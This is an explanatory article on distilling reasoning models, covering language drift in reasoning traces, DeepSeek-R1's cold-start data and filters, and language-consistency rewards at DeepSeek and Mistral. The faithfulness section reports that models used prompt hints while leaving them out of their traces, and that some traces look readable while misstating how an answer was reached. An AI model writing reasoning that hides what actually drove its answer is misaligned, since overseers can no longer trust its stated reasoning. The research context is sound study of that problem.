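# Readability filters and cold-start data in the distillation of reasoning models

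## How reasoning traces become training data and how their language drifts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words. Developers teach models to write useful traces mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training uses a score for each attempt to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers also often train one model on traces that another wrote while solving problems.

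As a side effect, reinforcement learning of this kind can make the traces hard for people to follow. They may switch between languages mid-sentence, lose ordinary grammar, or use familiar words in unfamiliar senses. Researchers call this movement away from human usage "language drift". It makes a model's work harder to check, and another model trained on the drifted traces may learn the odd language along with the mathematics.

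Developers reused reasoning traces as training data before the current reasoning models existed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, a 2022 method called STaR. In STaR, a model writes solutions, a filter keeps those that end in the right answer, and developers train the model on what remains. Later recipes work on a far larger scale, but the prominent published ones still score the final answer and not the individual steps.

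### One problem, from prompt to training example

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, is the usual case to study because the company described how it trained the model. For comparable models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, the details were unknown, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. In its own paper, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, prints a competition problem in the form in which it entered the training data. Take positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17, and let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

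$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}.$$

For exactly one $n$ is $S_n$ a whole number. The task is to find it, and the answer is 12.

Suppose this problem goes through the procedure that DeepSeek used for its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that has not been fine-tuned on worked examples. The prompt specifies one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer, but gives no advice on how to reason. The model writes a group of 16 separate attempts. A program compares each final answer with 12 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second, smaller rule rewards the correct use of the markers around the reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

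The training algorithm turns these rewards into a relative score for each attempt, the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If four of the 16 attempts reach 12, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final answer and places no direct requirement on the reasoning text.

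Once a model solves such problems fairly reliably, its attempts are worth collecting. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each problem and keep only those that pass stated tests, chiefly that the result is correct. The solution that DeepSeek prints comes from a corpus built this way. Its trace is conversational. The model treats the sum as the length of a path of sloping segments from the origin to the point $(17, n^2)$, then switches to calculus and gets $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. After a comment that this looks too simple, it goes back over the steps, then uses $289=17^2$ to find $n=12$ and $S_n=145$. A short, tidy solution follows the trace. The question, trace and solution together form one training example.

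Another model can now learn from the example by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the given text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $\pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the example, given the question and everything before that token. Every token counts, including each "Hmm" and "Wait". When the text comes from a different model, the procedure is called distillation, with a teacher that wrote the traces and a student that learns them. DeepSeek distilled six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning, and gave these students no reinforcement learning of their own.

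### Why the reward leaves the wording free

The two kinds of training treat the wording of a trace very differently. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls supervised fine-tuning a per-token update and contrasts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts whole responses. Outcome-based training also works on whole responses, and it has no human judge to object to the style. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the probability of a correct answer $y$ to a problem $x$ as

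$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x),$$

where the sum runs over all possible traces $z$. The reward depends on the left-hand side alone. A model can move probability from plain traces to strange ones at no cost, provided the strange ones lead to the right answer as often.

In an invented example, one attempt at the problem above ends with "289 is 17², so m − n² = 1 and m + n² = 289, hence n = 12." Another ends with "289 是 17², so m − n² = 1, 另一个 289, 所以 n = 12." Both earn a reward of 1, and every token in both receives the same advantage, so training makes the switch into Chinese more probable along with the algebra beside it.

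DeepSeek's training objective penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, so a model that begins to write oddly incurs some of this penalty. But DeepSeek-AI periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model, because the two can diverge considerably over thousands of steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the language can drift much more than how far it can eventually drift.

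R1-Zero's language drifted during training. As its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek also found "poor readability, and language mixing". A single response could contain several languages, and responses lacked formatting that would help a reader find the answer. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing may come from the base model, which had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The reinforcement learning problems were also all in either Chinese or English. DeepSeek described these flaws qualitatively, but gave them as a main reason for building R1 as a separate model.

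Language mixing is the easiest form of drift to spot, and arguably the mildest. Sullivan and Koller doubt that it always counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages in conversation. Their own example is harder to spot and more troubling. A small Llama model that they trained with outcome rewards on school mathematics wrote a trace that confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog, which the problem never gives. Because the words are English, a filter for foreign words would miss this drift in what they refer to.

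Sullivan and Koller stress that outcome rewards permit drift but do not cause it by themselves, and in their experiments drift appeared in two of three small models. The drift can also be slight. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compares several training rewards and finds the least legible traces under a reward for correctness alone, but their average score fell by only 2.1 points from a baseline in the low nineties.

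### The loop, and where developers intervene

Language drift could accumulate over repeated rounds of distillation. When a student is fine-tuned on traces from a teacher whose language has drifted, it learns the odd phrasing along with the good reasoning. Reinforcement learning may then carry the student's language further from ordinary usage. If developers use this student as the next teacher, the next generation starts from language that has already drifted and may drift further. The total drift can become large even if no single step looks alarming. But if the traces passed on in each round are close enough to ordinary language, each student may start afresh, and the drift need not accumulate.

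DeepSeek-R1 went through part of this loop before its release. Traces from R1-Zero went into the first training set of an intermediate model, and traces from that model went into the corpus for R1 and the six distilled students. Marjanović and colleagues point out that DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the large corpus, rather than continuing to train the intermediate model. The restart discarded any drift in the intermediate model's parameters, so at this stage drift could pass on only through the text, which made the selection of that text very important.

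Developers have four main safeguards, and R1's training used all of them.

Before reinforcement learning, developers fine-tune the model on cold-start data, a small set of readable worked examples, so that it starts with a legible style. DeepSeek used thousands of these examples, some of them corrected and rewritten outputs from R1-Zero. Cold-start data sets only the model's starting style and does not keep the model close to it during reinforcement learning.

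During reinforcement learning, developers can add a language-consistency reward. DeepSeek computed the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language and added it to the accuracy reward. Of the four measures, this is the only one that acts while the drift is happening, because it changes what reinforcement learning optimises. But the reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so a trace written wholly in the target language gets the full language reward even if it makes little sense.

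After reinforcement learning, developers can reject unreadable traces or rewrite them. DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before it fine-tuned R1. At an earlier stage, it used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to polish R1-Zero's traces and translate them into the language of the question. The rewritten traces became cold-start data for R1.

The order of events in DeepSeek-AI's account suggests that no single measure was enough. Although the model had started from readable examples, language mixing came back during reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts involved several languages, so the company added the language reward. After training with that reward, the model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so the company added the filters.

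### Readable, correct and faithful

All four measures aim at readability, meaning how well a specified reader can follow a trace. Results depend on the reader, so it has to be specified. It may be a person, an AI judge, or a weaker model that has to continue a partial trace, as in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). Readability is easily confused with the correctness of the answer or steps, and with faithfulness, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines by whether a trace reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer.

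A toy problem shows how they diverge. If a shop has seven boxes of 12 pens and sells five pens, how many pens are left? The answer is 79. The traces below are invented.

The trace "Seven boxes of 12 make 74 pens. After selling five, the shop has 69" is easy to read, and if the model really did make that multiplication error, the trace records it faithfully. Rejection sampling would discard the trace because the answer is wrong.

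A model calculating 12 × 7 − 5 might write "12 sevenwise, hold 84; strip five, gate 79." The answer is right, and the odd words may stand for exactly the operations the model carried out. Most readers would struggle with a longer passage in this style, but a reward for correct answers does not penalize it.

Suppose a reasoning trace reads, "Seven boxes of 12 make 82 pens. After selling three, the shop has 79." The prose is clear and 79 is the correct answer, but both steps are wrong, and a test of the final answer would miss the errors. Puduppully and colleagues measured how often correct answers come with invalid traces, using synthetic school mathematics in which a program can check every step. They trained models of 124 million parameters on valid traces only. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems,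 which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had sound syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentage will not carry over to large systems, but the errors appeared despite very clean training data.

A reasoning trace can be readable and correct in every step but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Consider the trace "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens. After selling five, the shop has 79." Suppose the prompt contained a stray note giving 79 as the answer, and the model copied that number and would have written 79 whatever the boxes held. The trace would then be unfaithful, although the same words could be faithful if the prompt had no note. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*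 (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models frequently based their answers on a hint in the prompt and left the hint out of their traces.

Du and colleagues also show that the wording of a single step may reveal little about its effect on the final answer. They restarted a model many times from successive points in its trace and counted how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible mistake looked almost interchangeable. The first left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

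DeepSeek filtered its reasoning data by checking the answers and the surface of the text, but neither check tests whether a trace is faithful. Rewriting can make a trace less faithful. When DeepSeek-V3 turned one of R1-Zero's traces into clean prose, the result was easier to read but was no longer the text from which R1-Zero had produced its answer.

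## Cold-start examples edited or written by people

People edited DeepSeek's cold-start set, but most of the reasoning in it came from a model. R1-Zero solved the problems, and human annotators and another language model then rewrote its traces as readable prose. A team led by Nvidia tried some training data in which people wrote the reasoning from scratch, and got poor results.

### How DeepSeek built the set

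According to an appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek started with thousands of varied reasoning problems. R1-Zero generated several traces for each at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and DeepSeek used 0.6 when it tested its models. The higher setting produces more varied traces, which gives developers more to choose from.

Programs then removed traces with wrong answers or an unreadable format. For mathematics, they used the algebra library sympy to parse the final expression and compare it with the known answer. Other rules checked for repetition and mixed languages. Programming problems took more work because DeepSeek had no access to the original test cases for the 7,655 problems it collected from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek used known correct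 solutions to remove faulty tests, then kept the tests that exposed known wrong solutions.

Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used these as examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more traces in the same style, and people checked all of the model's rewrites. DeepSeek-V3 translated traces into the language of the question. This could fix traces that a filter for mixed languages would miss, such as one written entirely in English for a problem in Chinese.

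DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution to follow each trace, because R1-Zero had given only the final answer after its reasoning. The prompt told the model not to add any step that was not in the trace and not to try to solve the problem itself. DeepSeek published no similar rule for rewriting the trace, where an editor could also add a step or hide a gap.

As an invented example, suppose R1-Zero answered the pens problem from the previous section with "We have 12 × 7 = 84. 减去 5, 得 79. Check 79 + 5 = 84." Annotators might keep the calculation and the check but rewrite them in conversational first-person English: "Okay, I need to work out how many pens are left. Seven boxes of 12 make 84, and the shop sells five, so that leaves 79. Let me check: 79 plus five is 84, so it works."

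Some examples did not come from R1-Zero. For very simple sums, such as 5 + 4, DeepSeek-V3 wrote traces modelled on a worked example to keep the answers concise. DeepSeek also tried prompting models directly for long answers that included reflection and verification. Marjanović and colleagues note that the exact composition of the set is unknown, and DeepSeek does not say how many traces people rewrote by hand. According to the published account, people chose the style and approved the results but did not write the reasoning themselves.

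### Why DeepSeek wanted a human style

DeepSeek describes its motive as "primarily product-driven". It preferred first-person traces that begin with understanding the problem and later include reflection and verification, because users tend to find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 uses "I" more often. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The company also wanted each response to stay in a single language, since mixed languages make it harder to follow and users less satisfied. The appendix does not mention making the reasoning easier to monitor or protecting later student models from drifted language.

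DeepSeek also wanted to avoid the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning it had seen when starting from the base model. It reports that designing the examples with "human priors", meaning people's assumptions about what good reasoning looks like, gave better performance than R1-Zero's.

But DeepSeek also acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors". The two remarks are compatible, since a human style could help a model over a training run as long as DeepSeek's and still steer it away from strategies that would help in a longer one. If so, readable examples have a drawback that would not show up in R1's scores. DeepSeek reports no experiment that would settle whether this happens.

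### What changed after the cold start

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage of training and named the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The table gives some of the results from *DeepSeek-R1*, rounded to whole numbers. AIME 2024 is the mathematics contest from the previous section, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its response. In ArenaHard, an AI judge compares pairs of responses to general requests.

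| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model, no cold start | 78 | 50 | 47 | 54 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on cold-start data | 59 | 58 | 72 | 77 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74 | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| Dev3 | New fine-tuning of the base model on the 800,000-example corpus | 78 | 65 | 78 | 76 |
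| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 80 | 66 | 83 | 92 |

Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at contest mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the lower mathematics score to the small size of the cold-start set. Reinforcement learning then recovered about 15 of the 19 points lost on AIME, and the later stages recovered the rest. Programming scores rose at every stage.

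The readable style may not have caused any of the fall from 78 to 59, because the two models also differed in training. R1-Zero had been through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, while Dev1 was the same base model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, with no reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on the same number of unedited traces might have scored just as low.

Comparing R1-Zero with Dev2 is fairer, since both went through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Dev2 scored four points lower on AIME and 14 points higher on LiveCodeBench, so even in this comparison the cold start neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt. Dev2 also trained with the language reward, which DeepSeek found to reduce performance slightly. To isolate the effect of the editing, DeepSeek would have needed two otherwise identical runs, one starting from raw R1-Zero traces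 and the other from edited versions of the same traces.

None of these benchmarks measures how readable the traces are. For ArenaHard, DeepSeek gave the judge only the final summary, to avoid length bias. R1-Zero's summaries contained little more than an answer, whereas the cold-start data taught Dev1 to write out a short solution. This difference in the summaries could account for much of the rise in the ArenaHard score from 54 to 77, even if the traces became no easier to read.

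### Reasoning that people wrote themselves

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested whether a handful of examples could turn a base model into a reasoning model, and whether people could write those examples. They took 50 problems from an online mathematics forum, at levels from the AIME to the harder USA Mathematical Olympiad. The base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They tested the fine-tuned model on 256 problems from recent contests, with 64 attempts at each, and measured both the average accuracy of single attempts and the accuracy of the majority answer.

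The team counted a fine-tuned model as a reasoning model only if it clearly beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model without long reasoning. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing reasoning model, to generate 512 solutions to each problem, and picked one correct solution per problem. After fine-tuning on just 20 of these traces, the base model met the standard easily, scoring 17.1% on single attempts against 11.7% for the larger model.

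For the human-written set, the team recruited former competitive problem solvers, who were by then students, professors and engineers. In the first version, they wrote out their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to imitate models such as R1. The second version divided each solution into labelled phases, including "But wait..." where the solver hit an obstacle. The third added a step of trying special cases, which teachers often recommend to students. In the fourth, the team reordered the text to match the order in which the solver had worked things out, because people usually write up a solution after finding it and so state conclusions before the steps that led to them.

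| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Single attempts (%) | Majority of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 QwQ traces | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| 50 human-written traces, version 1 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Version 2 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Version 3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Version 4 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions only | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions and examples | 10.0 | 15.6 |
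| No fine-tuning, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | 5.4 | 13.3 |

After fine-tuning on the human-written traces, the model performed about as well as it did with no fine-tuning and some QwQ traces in its prompt. Making the solutions look more like a reasoning model's did not help, and the first of the four versions scored best. The traces averaged roughly 3,000 tokens, only a little shorter than the QwQ traces, so length is unlikely to explain the gap.

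Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the problem, since several people wrote the solutions and each wrote out their reasoning differently. The edited versions give this some support. After a language model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) revised the fourth version, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4.5% to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another. The editing made the structure more uniform, but the fine-tuned models still fell short of a reasoning model.

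The team also removed the ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", from the QwQ traces, which lowered single-attempt accuracy only from 19.3% to 18.7%. Solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, at 21.2%. The team then had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct insert self-checks and reflection into ordinary solutions, but fine-tuning on 4,953 of these edited solutions gave an accuracy of only 11% to 12%, no better than the originals. The familiar phrases of a reasoning trace were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The way the traces develop seems to matter more, and the team suggests that the important feature is their consistent underlying structure.

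Two later findings are consistent with this. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compares human-written solutions with traces from a stronger model, usually one from the same family as the student. Fine-tuning on the model's traces could work better even when they ended in wrong answers. The paper's explanation is that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself than from correct text in an unfamiliar style. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) uses a larger dataset to test whether correctness matters, with 22,222 traces that reached the right answer and 25,778 that did not. Models learned long reasoning almost equally well from both sets, and the pattern held for science and programming.

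The comparison by Du and colleagues may have favored the machine traces. QwQ and the base model both come from Alibaba's Qwen series, so QwQ's traces were probably closer to the student's own output than anything the volunteers could write. Fifty examples is also a very small set, especially when several people wrote them. The team remains optimistic that careful human-written data could work.

For cold starts, a more important limit is that the team tested its models straight after fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning that a cold start is meant to prepare for. Human-written examples that give a low score at first might still make a reasonable starting point, because reinforcement learning could supply the skill later, but the team did not test this.

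Still, the results suggest that DeepSeek's choice was sensible. By editing R1-Zero's traces, DeepSeek could change the pronouns, language and formatting while keeping the order in which the model tried, checked and revised ideas. The ablation on common phrases suggests that some wording changes are harmless. It does not show how much rewriting would make a trace resemble the volunteers' solutions, and DeepSeek's annotators changed far more than ten phrases.

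### Does the style last?

There is some evidence that a cold start has lasting effects. R1 tends to write "I" in its traces, as the edited examples did. For the examples to have caused this, the habit had to persist through a first round of reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning of a fresh base model on new traces, and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward in the second round applied only to the final summary, so it did not directly encourage a friendlier voice in the trace. However, DeepSeek reports the pronoun only as a tendency, without counts, and other training data may have contributed.

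Marjanović and colleagues warn more broadly against assuming that reinforcement learning rediscovered human ways of thinking in R1, because data selection and fine-tuning may have introduced many of the human-like patterns. Puduppully and colleagues tested the influence of training text on small models in controlled experiments. Models trained on traces with valid but unnecessary steps produced much less efficient solutions. When the researchers instead shuffled a tenth of the tokens in part of each training trace, the models were nearly as accurate as those trained on clean text, but none of their traces passed verification. A model can thus inherit the quality of its training text, good or bad, with little effect on its answers. These models had only supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the inherited traits would survive reinforcement learning.

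*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a brief cold start to train the model to imitate several reasoning skills, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate those skills and improve results. According to the paper, strong reasoning systems almost always start with some supervision of this kind. However, reinforcement learning can consolidate a skill without preserving the language in which the model first learned it.

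*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a cold start whose effect fades. The team wanted models to reason in the language of the question, in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was weak in these languages, so they gave it a cold start. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, answered English problems directly in the target languages, and the team kept the responses that were correct and in the right language. The small model trained on this data for two passes before reinforcement learning.

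After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, 1.3% of the small model's traces were in the language of the question. Training methods that also rewarded the right language brought the share to between 81.0% and 99.9% from the same starting point. Liu and colleagues do not report the share just after the cold start, so the exact size of the loss is unknown. It was probably large, because in a separate run they fine-tuned the same model on similar data without reinforcement learning, and 97.9% of its traces were in the right language.

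The accuracy figures suggest a reason. The model trained only for correctness answered 41.9% of the non-English mathematics problems correctly, mostly by reasoning in English, while the fine-tuned model that stayed in the language of the question answered 15.7% correctly. The runs differ in other ways too, but English was evidently the easier language for this model to reason in.

A simplified calculation shows how a reward for correct answers can undo a cold start. Let $x$ be the share of traces in English, and let $p_E$ and $p_T$ be the success rates of English and target-language traces. The average reward is $xp_E+(1-x)p_T$, so English traces exceed the average by

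$$(1-x)(p_E-p_T).$$

Suppose the cold start has reduced English to 5% of traces, and that English traces succeed 40% of the time and target-language traces 20%. The average reward is then 0.21. With the advantage formula from the previous section, English traces score about +0.47 on average and target-language traces about −0.02. Training therefore makes English more common for as long as English traces succeed more often. If the two success rates are equal, both average advantages are zero, and the reward does not make either language more common.

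Stylistic features learned from cold-start examples should therefore last longest when they do not affect accuracy. The choice between "I" and "we" probably does not, which would explain why R1 kept the pronoun. The choice of language can affect accuracy, and in both R1's training and Liu and colleagues' experiment, readable examples alone did not keep it from changing. This explanation is inferred from a few cases. Neutral features can also change by chance over thousands of training steps, and no one has tracked a range of cold-start features through a long run to see which survive.

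*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) notes that a model's output can degrade during long reinforcement learning. It adds that the developers of R1 and several other models therefore trained them in rounds and repeated the cold start, fine-tuning the original checkpoint afresh before each new round.

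## Rewarding a single language during reinforcement learning

A reward for correct answers can pull a model away from the language of its cold start. A language-consistency reward counters this pull while reinforcement learning is under way. DeepSeek's version, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, is a simple fraction:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{target-language words in the trace}}{\text{all words in the trace}}.$$

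DeepSeek scored each reasoning trace by the fraction of its words that were in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 200 words in another language scored 0.8. It added this score directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning problems and general requests.

### How the language score affects training

The effect of a language score depends on the other attempts at the same problem, because training compares rewards within a group. DeepSeek used groups of 16, but four attempts are enough to illustrate the comparison. The example omits the small reward for correct formatting because it would be the same for all four.

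Suppose all four attempts are correct and their language scores are 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. The total rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under a reward for correctness alone, the four attempts would have received equal rewards and the model would have learned nothing from them. With the language score, training makes the two mixed-language traces less probable even though their answers are right.

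Suppose two attempts are correct but score 0.8 for language, while two are wrong and score 1.0. The totals are 1.8, 1.8, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. After normalization, the correct attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training reinforces the mixed-language traces, including their foreign words. A wrong attempt can never score higher than a correct one under this formula, because a correct attempt earns at least 1 in total and a wrong one at most 1.

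The language score therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker. It has the most influence on problems that the model always solves or always fails. When the model always fails, the score makes wrong answers in the right language more probable. On problems of medium difficulty, a brief switch of language has little effect. For example, if three of four attempts are correct and two of those three contain 0.4% foreign words, the clean correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the mixed ones about +0.57.

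Putting a share $f$ of the words into another language lowers the average reward by $f$. Mixing languages still increases the average reward overall if it raises the success rate by more than $f$. Frequent but very short switches therefore lose little reward, and R1's output fits this pattern. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave R1 Chinese versions of 500 competition mathematics problems. R1 switched between Chinese and English on 27.1% of them, but only 0.38% of its tokens were in a language other than the prompt's.

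### DeepSeek's test on a distilled student

DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the six students distilled from the R1 corpus. It trained this model further with reinforcement learning in two runs, one with the language reward and one without. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Math accuracy was comparable in the two runs, and coding accuracy was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable output.

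According to the appendix on the ablation, the student had the same cold-start data as R1, but according to the appendix on distillation, the students learned from the 800,000-example corpus. DeepSeek had cleaned both sets and removed traces with mixed languages from the larger one, yet the student began to mix languages once new reinforcement learning started. A developer who plans to put a distilled student through reinforcement learning therefore needs a safeguard against language mixing during that training too, however carefully the teacher's traces were filtered.

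The cause of the renewed mixing is less clear. The filters may have missed some mixed traces, but the student's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had also learned both Chinese and English before it was trained on any of DeepSeek's data. Reinforcement learning could have drawn on that knowledge even if the distillation data had been clean. DeepSeek shows the results as curves for one small model and does not report how readable the traces were to a person or a judge.

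### Mistral's smaller bonus

*Magistral* (2025) describes the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral. In early experiments without a language constraint, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in their outputs. Mistral found these outputs coherent but undesirable for users.

To prevent the mixing, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each attempt, a program removed mathematical notation and code from the problem, the trace and the answer. A standard language classifier, fastText, then assigned a language to each. If all three languages matched, the attempt earned a bonus of 0.1. Correct formatting earned another 0.1 and a correct answer 0.9. Mistral also prompted the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task.

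Mistral's bonus is all or nothing, so a trace that the classifier labels as French gets the full bonus even if it contains some English. In DeepSeek's scheme, each extra foreign word lowers the score a little.

Mistral's bonus also carries less weight in training than DeepSeek's. Mistral subtracts the group's mean reward, as DeepSeek does, but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. If all four attempts in a group are correct and two earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which differ from the mean by 0.05. If two correct attempts miss the bonus and two wrong ones earn it, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, which differ from the mean by 0.4. Mistral later rescales over a larger batch, but this does not change the relative size of the two signals if both groups are in the same batch. A difference in language alone therefore moves the model one-eighth as much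 as the difference in correctness, whereas DeepSeek's formula gives advantages of ±1 in both cases.

According to Mistral, the bonus and the translated problems were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little switching, while maintaining its performance. Mistral says the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set. These claims are hard to check because Mistral does not report how often the model mixed languages or compare it with an otherwise identical run. On AIME 2024, the larger model, Magistral Medium, solved 73.6% of the problems in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) when they were translated into six other languages. Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may have caused the gap, but notes that the starting model's scores fell by a similar amount outside English.

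Mistral then used traces from Magistral Medium to train a smaller model, Magistral Small. It collected correct traces from Medium's reinforcement learning, leaving out the early steps, when traces were short. It added responses Medium generated for a large set of other prompts and fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on the combined data. Further training with reinforcement learning raised this model's AIME 2024 score from 65.4% to 70.7%.

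The teacher was thus being trained with the language bonus while it produced much of the student's training text. Medium had no cold start on reasoning traces, so any consistency in its language came from the bonus, the prompt and the ordinary chat model it was trained from. Mistral mentions additional filtering of Small's data but not the rewriting of traces that DeepSeek used. It does not compare language mixing in Medium and Small, which would have shown whether Small inherited Medium's consistency.

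### When a small bonus fails

A bonus of 0.1 can be too small if the model reasons much better in another language. In the previous section's calculation, a bonus $b$ for using the target language reduces the amount by which English traces exceed the average reward to

$$(1-x)(p_E-p_T-b).$$

Here $x$ is again the share of traces in English. With the same success rates as before, 40% for English and 20% for the target language, a bonus of 0.1 slows the move to English but does not stop it. DeepSeek's formula gives a trace wholly in the target language a bonus of $b=1$ over one wholly in English, so a complete switch to English never increases the reward.

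Liu and colleagues tested a Mistral-style bonus of 0.1 in five languages. On their weakest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from R1, the bonus worked for French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai but not for Korean. The model answered 38.9% of the Korean problems correctly, but none of those answers had a Korean trace.

Of the five languages, Korean also showed the largest drop in accuracy, about 22 points, when the student was fine-tuned to reason in the language of the question. The original student, which rarely reasoned in Korean, solved 32.2% of the problems, while the fine-tuned version solved 10.3%. But the drop for Japanese was 19 points, and the bonus worked there, so the formula gives only a rough guide. English traces also have to appear during training before their higher success rate can influence the model.

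The table compares three training methods. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of traces in the question's language and the second is the percentage of correct answers, both averaged over non-English mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Reward for correctness only | With 0.1 language bonus | Full R3S method |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.3 / 41.9 | 81.0 / 32.0 | 99.9 / 36.2 |
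| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 / 48.1 | 99.9 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 / 63.0 | 99.9 / 55.6 | 100.0 / 63.7 |

The simple bonus lowered accuracy by between 7 and 11 points, far more than in DeepSeek's ablation. The full method recovered nearly all of the loss on the two Qwen3 models. It gives no reward to a correct answer in the wrong language, trains the model to translate problems, and supplies English hints when every attempt in the target language fails. Part of the accuracy loss from a language reward thus seems to come from weak skills in the target language, which further training can improve.

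### Whether mixing languages helps a model reason

The slight performance loss in DeepSeek's ablation led some researchers to suspect that language mixing is useful. Li and colleagues tested this directly on QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages on 77.4% of Chinese problems but only 0.6% of English ones. They blocked every English word, but not mathematical notation, while the model worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy on the 500 competition problems fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points.

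On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was stronger in Chinese on this kind of question but still switched to English out of habit. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm, and used it to guide the model's switching. This raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points, which suggests that the model's own switches were useful on average in some settings but often badly chosen.

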